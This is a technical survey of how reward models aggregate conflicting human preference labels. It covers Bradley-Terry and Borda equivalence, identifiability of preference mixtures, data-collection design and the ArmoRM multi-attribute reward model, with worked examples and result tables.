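# Mixture-of-experts reward models for conflicting human preferences

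## How one reward score averages conflicting labels

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how much people will like the response. Chatbot developers use it as a stand-in for human judges. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The developers then train a second model, the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Annotators often disagree about a response, but it gets only one score, so that score has to balance their preferences. A mixture-of-experts reward model has several scoring functions, called expert heads, and a router that sets how much weight each head gets for a given input. Its designers hope that opposed preferences will end up in different heads instead of cancelling out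 in one. To judge whether this could work, we first need to know how an ordinary reward model handles disagreement.

### From labels to a margin

A preference label records that an annotator saw a prompt and two responses and chose one of them. It usually carries no reason, and developers commonly pool the labels without the annotators' identities. To turn labels into scores they mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model:

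P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the margin, which is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 about 73%, and a margin of 3 about 95%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This means minimising the sum of log(1 + e^(−margin)) over all labelled pairs (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The loss is large when the model ranks a pair against its label and close to zero when it agrees by a wide margin, so two opposite labels on the same pair pull the scores in opposite directions.

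Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A over answer B. Writing m for r(A) − r(B), the average loss per label is

−0.6 log σ(m) − 0.4 log σ(−m)

Its derivative is σ(m) − 0.6, so the minimum lies where σ(m) = 0.6, which gives m = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose everyone in a lukewarm crowd slightly prefers A and would pick it 60% of the time, while in a divided crowd 60% of people would always pick A and 40% would always pick B. Both crowds produce 60% of labels for A, and therefore the same margin of 0.41. A developer who reads that margin as "nearly a tie" is right about the lukewarm crowd but wrong about everyone in the divided one, since each of them has a consistent preference. With one comparison per annotator, no loss function could tell the two crowds apart, because their labels are the same. The next section discusses what data would help.

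### Three answers and two groups

With three answers, averaging can change the order of the scores as well as the distance between them. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers a, b, c from best to worst, the other 40% rank them b, c, a, and everyone labels consistently. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives an answer two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for last place.

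| Answer | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

So b wins, although 60% prefer a to both b and c. Voting theorists call an option like a, which beats every other option head to head, a Condorcet winner. Critics have long objected that the Borda count can fail to choose a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the defects that reward learning inherits.

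A Bradley-Terry model does the same with these labels. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, b's best-fitting score is about 0.31 higher than a's and about 1.55 higher than c's. The fitted model then predicts that 42% of annotators prefer a to b, but 60% actually do. Each answer's single score has to fit two comparisons, and b's unanimous victory over c raises b's score more than a's 60% victory over c raises a's.

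Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this holds in general. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but does not reach the reward model, such as who the annotator was or which standard they applied. For each comparison the hidden context comes from a fixed distribution, so the learner can observe only p(x, y), the overall share of comparisons in which x beats y. An answer's Borda count is, up to a constant factor, its total share of wins against the alternatives. They proved that ordinary preference learning scores x higher than y exactly when x has the higher Borda count. They assume a finite set of alternatives, unlimited labels, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a scoring function that can give any alternative any score. A small penalty on large scores guarantees a unique solution.

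The proof is short enough to follow. At the optimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. Leaving the penalty aside, this yields for every answer x

Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y), summing over the other answers y

The right side is the Borda count, which for a in the example is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, as in the table. Counting a comparison of x with itself as half a win on both sides of the equation makes the left side the same strictly increasing function of r(x) for every answer, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. The equation predates language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo, with Bradley and Terry among those who later rediscovered it.

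The winner can change when the assumptions fail. Without c in the pool, a wins by the margin of 0.41 computed above, so the result between the other two answers depends on whether c is included, even though nobody ranks it first. For a language model, the pool is whatever answers the developers sampled, and these tend to cluster around a few ways of saying the same thing. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Procaccia and colleagues that Bradley-Terry scores are not stable when near-duplicates are added to the pool.

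Many developers also take a majority vote among the annotators of each pair before training. In the example, this apparent data cleaning reverses the result, because a wins both of its majority contests and so ranks first. Halpern and colleagues identify the resulting rule as Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

A real reward model cannot assign scores to responses independently, because it computes them all from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that, when scores are linear in fixed features, the fitted model can rank two responses in the wrong order even if every annotator prefers the same one. The Borda theorem describes the result of training under ideal conditions, which a given network may not reach. This caveat applies to experts too, since an expert head is often a linear layer on top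 of a shared language model, called the backbone.

b may be a reasonable winner, since everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% of annotators rank a last. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones; the classic objection is that it rewards blandness. A developer might well choose Borda, but the problem is that most developers got it from their loss function without ever choosing a voting rule.

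Borda also ignores how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most of the applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so their labels teach the assistant to leave it out. This helps them slightly but harms the rest a lot. They also prove that no method using only such comparisons can always fix this. Suppose one option is worth 0 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half. If those values change to 1 and −3, the second option's average benefit falls from +1 to −1, but the labels stay the same.

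### Where conflicting labels come from

Hidden context covers different causes of conflicting labels, and a builder of experts has to distinguish them. Different annotators may prefer different responses in the same pair. The preferred response may also change with the criterion, such as clarity or creativity, even if one person does all the labelling. Or a label may be careless or uncertain, because the annotator missed a factual error or had no real preference and picked one.

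Much of the disagreement between annotators seems to have causes other than carelessness. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, cites agreement rates of 60% to 75% and concludes that at least a quarter of the labels are noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the disagreements in two datasets with several annotators per pair. Leaving out pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences or saw ties, they found opposed preferences in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Response length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt in about a fifth of both. Errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%. These shares are approximate, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately about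 the causes (a chance-corrected agreement of just under 0.6). Even so, errors would have to be far more common than this for "noise" to describe all of the disagreement.

Quan's own experiment gives similar evidence. Three annotators ranked one group of response pairs directly. For another group, they first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, and then gave an overall preference. They agreed more on the individual qualities than on the direct rankings, and they also agreed more on the overall preference. We would expect this if they disagreed partly about how to weigh the qualities, but scoring five qualities first may also have made them pay more attention.

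A dispute over length could count as a conflict between people or between criteria, depending on what the builder can find out. A user can state a criterion in a few words ("keep it short"), but the builder has to learn personal taste from information about the person. Labels can also conflict because of criteria alone. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, annotators labelled one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, so the hidden context is a criterion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels and both together. They tested the models on pairs of a safe response and a "jailbroken" one, meaning a harmful answer to a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training.

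| Training labels | Jailbroken response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored between the other two on both tests. An appendix explains that the original labels gave an earlier combined model little conflict to average. The helpfulness prompts were mostly ordinary requests and the harmlessness prompts were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the model could recognise the type of prompt and apply the matching standard. To create a true conflict, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. Someone who looked only at the earlier model's scores could easily have concluded that it separated two criteria, when it had learned to tell two topics apart. The same mistake is possible whenever a router reads the prompt.

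Pure noise is the least harmful of the three causes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across answers, then, under a mild further condition, the learned reward ranks answers by average benefit. Conflict between groups breaks the independence, because whatever raises one group's value of a may lower its value of b.

Trained reward models can score the two responses in a divided pair almost as far apart as those in a pair where annotators agree, even though the calculation with 60% and 40% gives a small margin. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model to aggregated HelpSteer2 ratings, on a five-point scale, and measured the average gap between its scores for the two responses. The gap was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed, 1.34 on pairs where they had strong opposite preferences, and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie.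 Aggregating the ratings hides the minority, which may explain part of the result, but the researchers also found confident scores on divided pairs when they trained on every individual label.

### Experts and routers

The idea of dividing such work among several small networks long predates reward models. In 1991, *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, by Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, addressed the interference that occurs when one network learns different subtasks at different times and learning one disturbs the parameters used for another. The paper used several expert networks and a gating network, now usually called a router, which takes the input and gives each expert a weight, with the weights summing to one. An error then mostly changes the experts responsible for that case. Jacobs and colleagues also noticed that the experts cooperated if training measured the error of their blended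 output, and specialised if training treated the router's weights as probabilities of picking a single expert. The same difference appears in reward models between averaging rewards and mixing probabilities.

They tested the method on four vowels spoken by 75 men, women and children, with two acoustic measurements per recording. Mixtures of four or eight very simple experts reached the target error in about 1,100 passes through the data, while ordinary networks of similar size needed 2,200 to 2,400. Both kinds got 90% of the test cases right. In every run, all but two or three experts ended up with a weight of practically zero, even in the mixtures of eight. The remaining experts divided the work by the kind of input rather than by speaker, with some handling one easily confused pair of vowels and some the other.

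In his lecture notes *Mixtures of Experts*, Hinton distinguishes dividing data by the input alone from dividing it by the relationship between input and output. Conflicting preferences require the second approach, because people label the same prompt and pair of responses differently. A router that reads only the prompt must give the same weights to both groups.

In today's language models, "expert" usually means something else, a block inside the network. A router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of these blocks, which lets engineers add parameters without adding computation per token (*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, 2026). Researchers dispute what such experts specialise in. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes one camp that says broad domains like biology and another that says surface syntax, and itself argues for narrow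 operations, such as predicting what follows "and" or "or". *RouterInterp* (2026) examined the subsets of a large text collection and found that most experts received tokens from each subset in roughly the same proportions as in the whole collection. On any of these accounts, the experts differ in how they process text. A reward model built on such a network may contain many experts and still return a single score, and it will choose b over a like any other single-score model.

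When experts are meant to represent preferences, each one is a complete scoring function that rates a response separately. Quan, who claims to be the first to use mixtures of experts in reward modelling, gave each type of task its own expert, which contains further experts for particular qualities. The aim was to reduce interference between tasks. A model trained only on role-play ranked 56.7% of role-play test pairs correctly, compared with 52.0% for one also trained on small talk and text writing. Task experts may prevent this interference, but each still averages over all the annotators who labelled its task.

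### What a builder has to decide

If the separation succeeds perfectly in the three-answer example, one expert scores a, b and c at 2, 1 and 0, and the other scores them at 0, 2 and 1. A static mixture, whose weights are the same for every input, might use 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted sums are then 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4, so b wins again. Doubling the first expert's scores doesn't change its ranking, but a then wins by 2.4 to 2.0. Even with the right experts, the winner still depends on the weights and on the scale of each expert's scores.

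The builder must first decide whether each expert represents a group of people, a criterion or a kind of task. If experts represent groups of people, it also matters which group each one represents. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two groups of equal size that choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. A model that swaps these probabilities still matches the overall share of 50% but misrepresents both groups.

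Each expert can be assigned a criterion or group in advance, which requires labels for each criterion or group, or the experts can be learned from ordinary preference pairs, which requires that the pairs contain enough information to tell groups apart. The model must then combine the experts' scores to predict the preference labels. *PrefMoE* (2026), a reward model for sequences of states and actions, averages the experts' rewards before it computes a preference probability. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) instead assumes that one unobserved expert determines the preference in each pair, and averages the experts' preference probabilities.

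The router can take only the prompt as input, as the first stage of *MiCRo* (2025) does, or it can also receive context, such as a stated criterion or facts about the user. It needs such context to treat two people who send the same prompt differently. The policy can then train on one weighted sum of the experts' scores, so that the choice between a and b depends on the weights and scales. Alternatively, it can train on the separate scores, with an explicit rule for what to do when they disagree.

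## What preference data must contain before groups can be told apart

A reward model can learn one expert per group of people from ordinary preference pairs, without group labels, only if different groupings would produce different data. A mixture is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its groups and their sizes, except for the order of the groups. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (2020) points out that without identifiability no algorithm can be consistent, meaning that none is guaranteed to approach the true groups as the data grow.

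### One pair and three crowds

Suppose 60% of the labels on a pair of answers favour answer A. This could happen because everyone chooses A with probability 0.6, or because 60% of people always choose A and 40% never do. It could also happen if 75% of people choose A with probability 0.75 and the other 25% with probability 0.15, because 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.6. With two groups there are three unknowns (the size of one group and each group's probability of choosing A), and the share of labels for A gives only one equation, which isn't enough to determine them.

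Now suppose each annotator labels several similar pairs, each with a short answer (the A-type) and a long one. Suppose also that each annotator's chance of choosing the short answer stays the same from pair to pair, and that one choice doesn't influence the next.

| Crowd | A-type on one pair | A-type on both of two | A-type on all of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
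| Divided | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An anonymous dataset contains only the first column of numbers. Even a million anonymous labels would not distinguish the three crowds, but two labels from each of fifty people would usually be enough to tell the lukewarm crowd from the divided one.

Two labels per person can show that people differ, but not what the groups are. For example, two equal groups that choose the A-type with probabilities 0.86 and 0.34 match the mixed crowd on the first two columns. They differ only at the third label, where the probability of choosing the A-type all three times is 0.34 instead of 0.32. Each further group adds two unknowns, a size and a probability, so M groups need at least 2M − 1 labels per person on similar pairs. Telling the mixed crowd from the lukewarm one by two standard errors would take about 200 people with two labels each. Telling the 75/25 split from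 the equal split by the same margin would take about 2,000 people with three labels each.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much the anonymous labels on a pair leave open. They write +1 for a choice of A and −1 for a choice of B, and define three quantities:

- μ is the average label, which is 0.2 in the example.
- τ is the variance, across people, of each person's own average label. It measures lasting disagreement.
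- α is the share of responses that would favour neither answer if the form allowed it. A forced choice turns these into coin flips.

Anonymous forced choices provably determine only μ. For a given μ, α can be anywhere from 0 to 1 − |μ|, and τ anywhere from 0 to 1 − α − μ². If everyone in the example has a preference, τ can therefore range from 0 (the lukewarm crowd) to 0.96 (the divided crowd), with the mixed crowd at 0.27. For any two crowds with the same μ, a test that uses only these labels is wrong at least half the time on one of them.

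Two labels from the same person determine τ:

τ = average of (first label × second label) − μ²

In an equivalent form that is easier to use, τ/2 is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person's two labels disagree. Two different people disagree 48% of the time in all three crowds, but one person's labels differ 48% of the time in the lukewarm crowd, 34.5% in the mixed one and never in the divided one. An option to abstain determines α just as directly. Developers can also train on labelled ties, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) did for translation and summarisation in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, though telling indifference from disagreement is a separate problem.

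The formula for τ assumes that a person's two labels are independent given that person's tastes. An annotator who sees the same pair twice may remember the first answer and repeat it, which makes weak preferences look like strong disagreement between annotators. Showing similar pairs instead avoids this, but if the pairs are less alike than the builder thinks, annotators who do strongly disagree can appear to have only weak preferences.

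Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data built to match the theorems. They give sample sizes for testing whether τ and α on a pair lie above chosen thresholds. If both lie 0.1 away from their thresholds, a 95% guarantee requires about 61,000 anonymous labels and 15,000 repeated ones for a single pair. These sample sizes are very conservative, since 512 anonymous labels and at most 64 of each richer kind were enough in their simulations. But preference datasets often have only one label per pair, so a builder has to combine evidence from many pairs.

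### Rankings of several items

One way to get several linked choices from a person is to ask for a ranking. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) does this for robots. A person ranks K trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, from best to worst. Each ranking comes from one of M reward functions, but the data don't record which one. The learning algorithm estimates the functions R₁ to R_M, each a weighted sum of known features, and the probability α_m of each (here α refers to group size, not abstaining).

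Their model of a ranking is a mixture of Plackett-Luce models. For a ranking a₁, a₂, …, a_K it gives

P(ranking) = Σₘ αₘ Πᵢ [ exp(Rₘ(aᵢ)) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(Rₘ(aⱼ)) ]

The fraction is the probability that aᵢ is ranked first among the items still left. The person picks a favourite from all K items, then a favourite from the remaining K − 1, and so on. Because the product is inside the sum over m, one reward function governs the whole ranking. This links the person's choices to each other, which anonymous pairs don't do. With K = 2 the formula becomes a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

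Myers and colleagues show that the mixture is generically identifiable if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. "Generically" means for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, which a random draw would hit with probability zero. Rankings of six items are therefore enough for two groups, and rankings of eight items for up to six groups.

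The condition, from *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016), is sufficient but not necessary. The paper also proves that k groups are not identifiable if there are at most 2k − 1 items altogether. Two groups need at least four items, and four are enough. The rankings needn't be complete. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that two groups over four or more items are identifiable if people name their top three in order. Top-two rankings combined with comparisons of all pairs are also enough, as are favourites chosen from sets of two, three and four items.

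Myers and colleagues used two reward functions and six trajectories per question in their experiments. They first simulated 100 pairs of people and asked each pair 15 questions. With more answers, a model with two reward functions came closer to the true ones, while the median error of a model with only one stayed roughly constant. They also tested choosing each question by how informative its answer was likely to be. This took about 35% less data than random questions in a simulated lunar lander, and about 25% less in data from a real robot arm.

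Two studies with human participants then compared chosen questions with random ones. In one, 24 people ranked lunar-lander flights. Before each question, they were told to value either a soft landing (60% of the time) or a long stay in the air (40%), and the learner was not given this instruction. In the other, 26 people worked in pairs, ranking videos of a robot that put a banana on one of three shelves. A random draw decided which member of the pair answered each question. Each lunar-lander participant and each robot pair ranked 40 sets, of which 15 were chosen, 15 were random, and 10 were for testing. In the lander study, 9 or 10 chosen questions matched the result of 15 random ones. In the robot study, choosing the questions reduced the number needed by about 10%.

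In the lander study, the hidden variable is the criterion, since the same person ranks under both instructions, while in the robot study it is the person. The model treats the two cases alike because it assigns each ranking to a reward function separately, regardless of who gave the previous one. So even a mixture recovered perfectly from anonymous rankings doesn't show whether its parts are people or criteria. Both studies also measured how well the model predicted new rankings, which is weaker evidence of correct separation than the simulations provide, because the true reward functions were known in the simulations.

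### Whether pairs can ever be enough

Myers and colleagues conclude from Zhao and colleagues' limit that pairwise methods don't extend to several reward functions, in the sense that pairs are insufficient in some constructed cases. Yet *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proved that a mixture of two Bradley-Terry models with at least five items is generically identifiable from pairwise comparisons alone, even if each annotator labels only one pair.

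The two results are compatible because the limit of Zhao and colleagues counts the items in the whole pool, so five items compared two at a time still count as five. With two groups and n items, the unknowns are n − 1 free scores for each group, because only differences between scores matter, and one group size. The data provide one share for every pair of items.

| Items in the pool | Observable shares | Unknowns with two groups |
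|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |

Five is the smallest number of items that gives more equations than unknowns, but this doesn't guarantee a single solution. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote the problem as a system of polynomial equations and used algebraic geometry to show that checking one suitable example settles nearly all cases. They then checked an example by computer.

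The theorem requires many people to compare all ten pairs from the same five items. Film ratings or sports results might look like this, but language-model data usually don't. If a dataset has one pair per prompt and each group can score every response freely, P prompts supply at most P shares of people preferring one response to the other. The two groups have 2P + 1 unknowns, so every new prompt increases the shortage. Comparing all pairs among five responses would fix this for each prompt separately, but only the group sizes would then connect one prompt with the next. If each group had 50% of the people, anonymous labels would not show which group on the first prompt was which on the second.

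In a real reward model, the backbone connects comparisons from different prompts, because each expert head scores every response from the same features. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* contains a generic identifiability result for mixtures whose scores depend on features in this way. One pair per prompt may therefore be enough in principle to tell groups apart.

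An important exception for conflicting preferences is the population considered in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026), where half the people weight the features by a vector β and the other half by −β. One half prefers A with probability σ(m) and the other with probability σ(−m), where m is the margin. These probabilities add up to 1, so every pair splits 50/50 whatever β is, and no number of such pairs is enough to tell whether the population holds strong opposite views or none.

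Opposing preferences can also cancel within part of a population. Suppose 55% of people have a margin of m on some pair and 45% have a margin of −m. The share choosing A is 0.55σ(m) + 0.45σ(−m), which equals 0.45 + 0.1σ(m). If instead 10% hold the majority's view and 90% choose between the two with equal probability, the share is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1σ(m). This equals the first population's share on every pair, so a builder could not tell a nearly even conflict from near-universal indifference.

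The theorem for two Bradley-Terry models still holds, because exactly opposite groups have measure zero among all possible pairs of groups. But if tastes vary continuously, a population can contain both a taste and its exact opposite, and then anonymous pairs don't determine the amount of opposition. And if two groups are nearly opposite, their data differ only slightly from what a different population would produce, so the number of labels needed to distinguish them can be very large. Builders most want separate experts when opposed groups are similar in size.

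### Several labels from a known annotator

Keeping an annotator identifier with each label restores the information in the table of three crowds, because the learner can update its estimate of a person's group after each label. In the mixed crowd, 25% of people belong to the minority that usually rejects the A-type answer. The probability that a person belongs to this minority rises to 53% after one rejection and to 93% after three out of three. Earlier results on ranking mixtures often relied on such data. Zhang and colleagues note that one important method needs at least three comparisons from the same type of user.

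Learning a person's complete preferences takes far more data than placing them in a group. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one can solve for an individual's weights if the comparisons vary along every feature and one knows that person's probability of choosing each answer. The number of comparisons must then grow with the number of features, and a language model's internal representation has thousands. Members of a group share their weights, so a few labels can place a person in a group, and all members' labels can then train that group's expert.

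One experiment simulated 1,500 users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions per user. The method alternates between estimating each user's probable group and training one policy per group. Even with 32 labels per user, the best policy for each country was within three percentage points of a single model's accuracy. It was more accurate than the single model for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. User identifiers make groups recoverable, but separating the groups may help little on questions where they mostly agree.

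Even with an identifier, the groups may reflect which prompts people labeled rather than what they prefer. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that prompts are equally likely across preference types. That assumption fails if programmers label the coding prompts and novelists label the stories. Two of the model's experts could then fit the data by topic, and nobody could tell whether a programmer and a novelist would have disagreed about the same story. Assigning prompts at random solves this problem. On a public chat service, users write their own prompts, so a builder would need to show everyone some of the same pairs.

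### Choosing among three responses

The 2026 paper by Chidambaram and colleagues is subtitled *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*. "Ternary" here means that a person picks the best of three responses, not that they compare two responses and can also declare a tie. The choice links two comparisons, since the same person preferred the winner to both of the others.

Opposing preferences can cancel out in pairwise comparisons but still show up when people choose among three answers. Suppose half of a population scores three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half scores them at −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone chose at random. When people choose among all three, 44% pick the first answer, 12% the second and 44% the third. Random choice would give each answer a third, so the middle answer's low share reveals the two groups.

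The general result is a theorem by Fox and colleagues from econometrics, which Chidambaram and colleagues apply to preference data. It assumes that a person's score for a response is a weighted sum of known features, and that people choose by the softmax rule, the extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options. One choice from each of infinitely many people then determines the whole distribution of weights, even if people form no distinct groups, under four conditions:

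- Each choice is among at least three responses.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- The features of each response can take any value in some region around zero.
- The moments of the distribution of weights don't grow too fast, which holds for most common distributions.

A language model's responses hardly fill a region of its feature space, and the features of a trained backbone are learned. The theorem also assumes unlimited data. It shows that three-way choices contain information that pairs lack, but not how many such choices a builder would need.

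Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on the hardest case. They defined three artificial personalities by their weights on five traits. The first two were exact opposites and each made up 30% of the population, while the third made up 40%. Each simulated user made a single choice among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". The table shows how often the best policy for each personality ranked a pair correctly.

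| Training | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Groups learned from choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Groups learned from pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Three-way choices helped both opposed personalities and slightly hurt the third, which agrees with the theory about where two-way choices fail. But a three-way choice also carries more information, and the comparison doesn't separate that advantage from the effect on identifiability. The models with known groups are still 18 to 19 points ahead, a gap larger than the improvement. Part of the gap comes from those models' larger dataset, and the researchers acknowledge that the learning method can settle on poor solutions.

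### Response times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, keep anonymous pairs and single labels but add the time each person took to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for A or B accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary at +b or −b. The average rate of accumulation, v, is the difference between the two answers' values to that person, so strong preferences tend to produce quick choices. Ignoring response time, the probability of choosing A is σ(2bv), which is the Bradley-Terry rule again.

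Their estimator multiplies each choice, coded +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the products. They derive the weight so that the product equals v on average, for any v. The overall average then converges to the mean of v across people, even if each person appears only once. If everybody has the same boundary b, they can estimate it from the distribution of response times.

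This estimator recovers the average benefit of an answer, which comparisons alone cannot always reveal, but it doesn't recover the groups that a builder of separate experts needs. A crowd in which everyone mildly prefers A can have the same average as a crowd split between strong supporters and strong opponents, and the estimator is designed to return the same number for both. Under the model, the split crowd would answer faster, so response times might contain evidence of division, but Echenique and colleagues give no method for extracting it. The average is a good target for a single score. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that one policy for a mixed population should follow the average reward across types, and that learning to do so requires additional information about annotators.

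Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. They compared its estimate with the average of the participants' individually fitted preferences. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without, so the practical gain here was small. Choosing between sums of money is much quicker than reading two long answers. With language-model responses, much of the recorded time would be reading time, which varies with length and with the reader. The method can allow for time spent on things other than deciding, but the result may not carry over unchanged.

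### What to collect

For experts that represent groups of people, the most useful addition is a pseudonymous annotator identifier on every label. It is easy to record when the labels come in, but developers usually can't reconstruct it afterwards. For the same budget, the data is better for telling groups apart if each annotator labels several pairs with the same contrast, such as short against long or cautious against direct. A builder who expects two groups needs at least three such pairs per person, and in practice more, because real pairs are never perfectly alike. Varying the wording and topic within a contrast keeps annotators from repeating a remembered answer. Assigning pairs to annotators at random keeps the inferred groups from reflecting topics instead of people. Testing also requires some pairs that many annotators label.

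If privacy rules forbid identifiers, annotators can choose the best of three responses or rank a larger set, so that at least the choices within one question come from the same person. To tell two groups apart, the theory requires four or more responses per prompt, with different people seeing different sets of three. An option to abstain is worth including in either design, and response times are worth logging if the builder also wants one average score.

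The form should also record the instruction the annotator was given. If it recorded only who the annotator was, labels that one person gave under different criteria would appear to reflect a single preference.

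## Experts defined by named attributes or tasks

If the data cannot reveal groups of people, a builder can assign each expert an attribute or task in advance. One expert might score clarity and another honesty, or one might handle role-play and another factual questions. Each expert then trains on labels for its own attribute or task, so the builder doesn't need to infer anything hidden. But attributes and tasks describe responses or prompts rather than the people judging them. Two people can agree that one answer is clearer and another more creative and still prefer different answers.

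### Nineteen rated attributes

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM, a well-known model of this kind, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained its heads on ratings instead of preference pairs, because pairs lose information. A pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

The backbone is a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters that had already served as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. It turns a prompt x and a response y into a vector h(x, y), and each of 19 expert heads is a linear function of that vector:

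rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · h(x, y)

Wang and colleagues froze the backbone and fitted the heads by least-squares regression, which needed only a CPU. The ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, come from eight datasets. HelpSteer, for example, has ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, while BeaverTails marks responses only as safe or unsafe. No response has all 19 ratings, so the regression ignores the missing ones.

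Two of the heads score helpfulness, one based on ratings from HelpSteer and the other on ratings from UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues explain that they kept similar attributes separate because the raters and their instructions differed. HelpSteer was rated by 200 people in the United States, and UltraFeedback by GPT-4, so the two heads partly represent two kinds of rater. Within HelpSteer, least squares fits the average rating, so the helpfulness head doesn't capture any disagreement among the 200 people about what is helpful.

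Most of the heads gave higher scores to more verbose responses. The router's weights can't be negative, so it could not have subtracted this bias itself. Wang and colleagues corrected each head before routing:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbosity

Each λᵢ was chosen so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with the verbosity score across UltraFeedback. This removes the verbosity bias on average over that dataset, but a head may still favour long answers to some kinds of prompt.

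The router is a small neural network that reads the backbone's representation of the prompt alone, without the response. It produces 19 weights gᵢ(x), and the final score is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y)

ArmoRM averages rewards. To train the router, Wang and colleagues froze the rest of the model and minimised the Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs from ten datasets. The loss uses σ(β(R_chosen − R_rejected)) as the probability of the observed label, where β is learned and starts at 100. Scores built from ratings between 0 and 1 differ very little, and a difference of 0.02 becomes a margin of 2 when β is 100, which gives a probability of 88%.

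The model was tested on RewardBench, a set of response pairs, each with one response that counts as correct. The overall score combines four categories at full weight and a fifth at half weight.

| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Bradley-Terry model | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| 19 heads, same weights for every prompt | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 |
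| 19 heads with the router | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |

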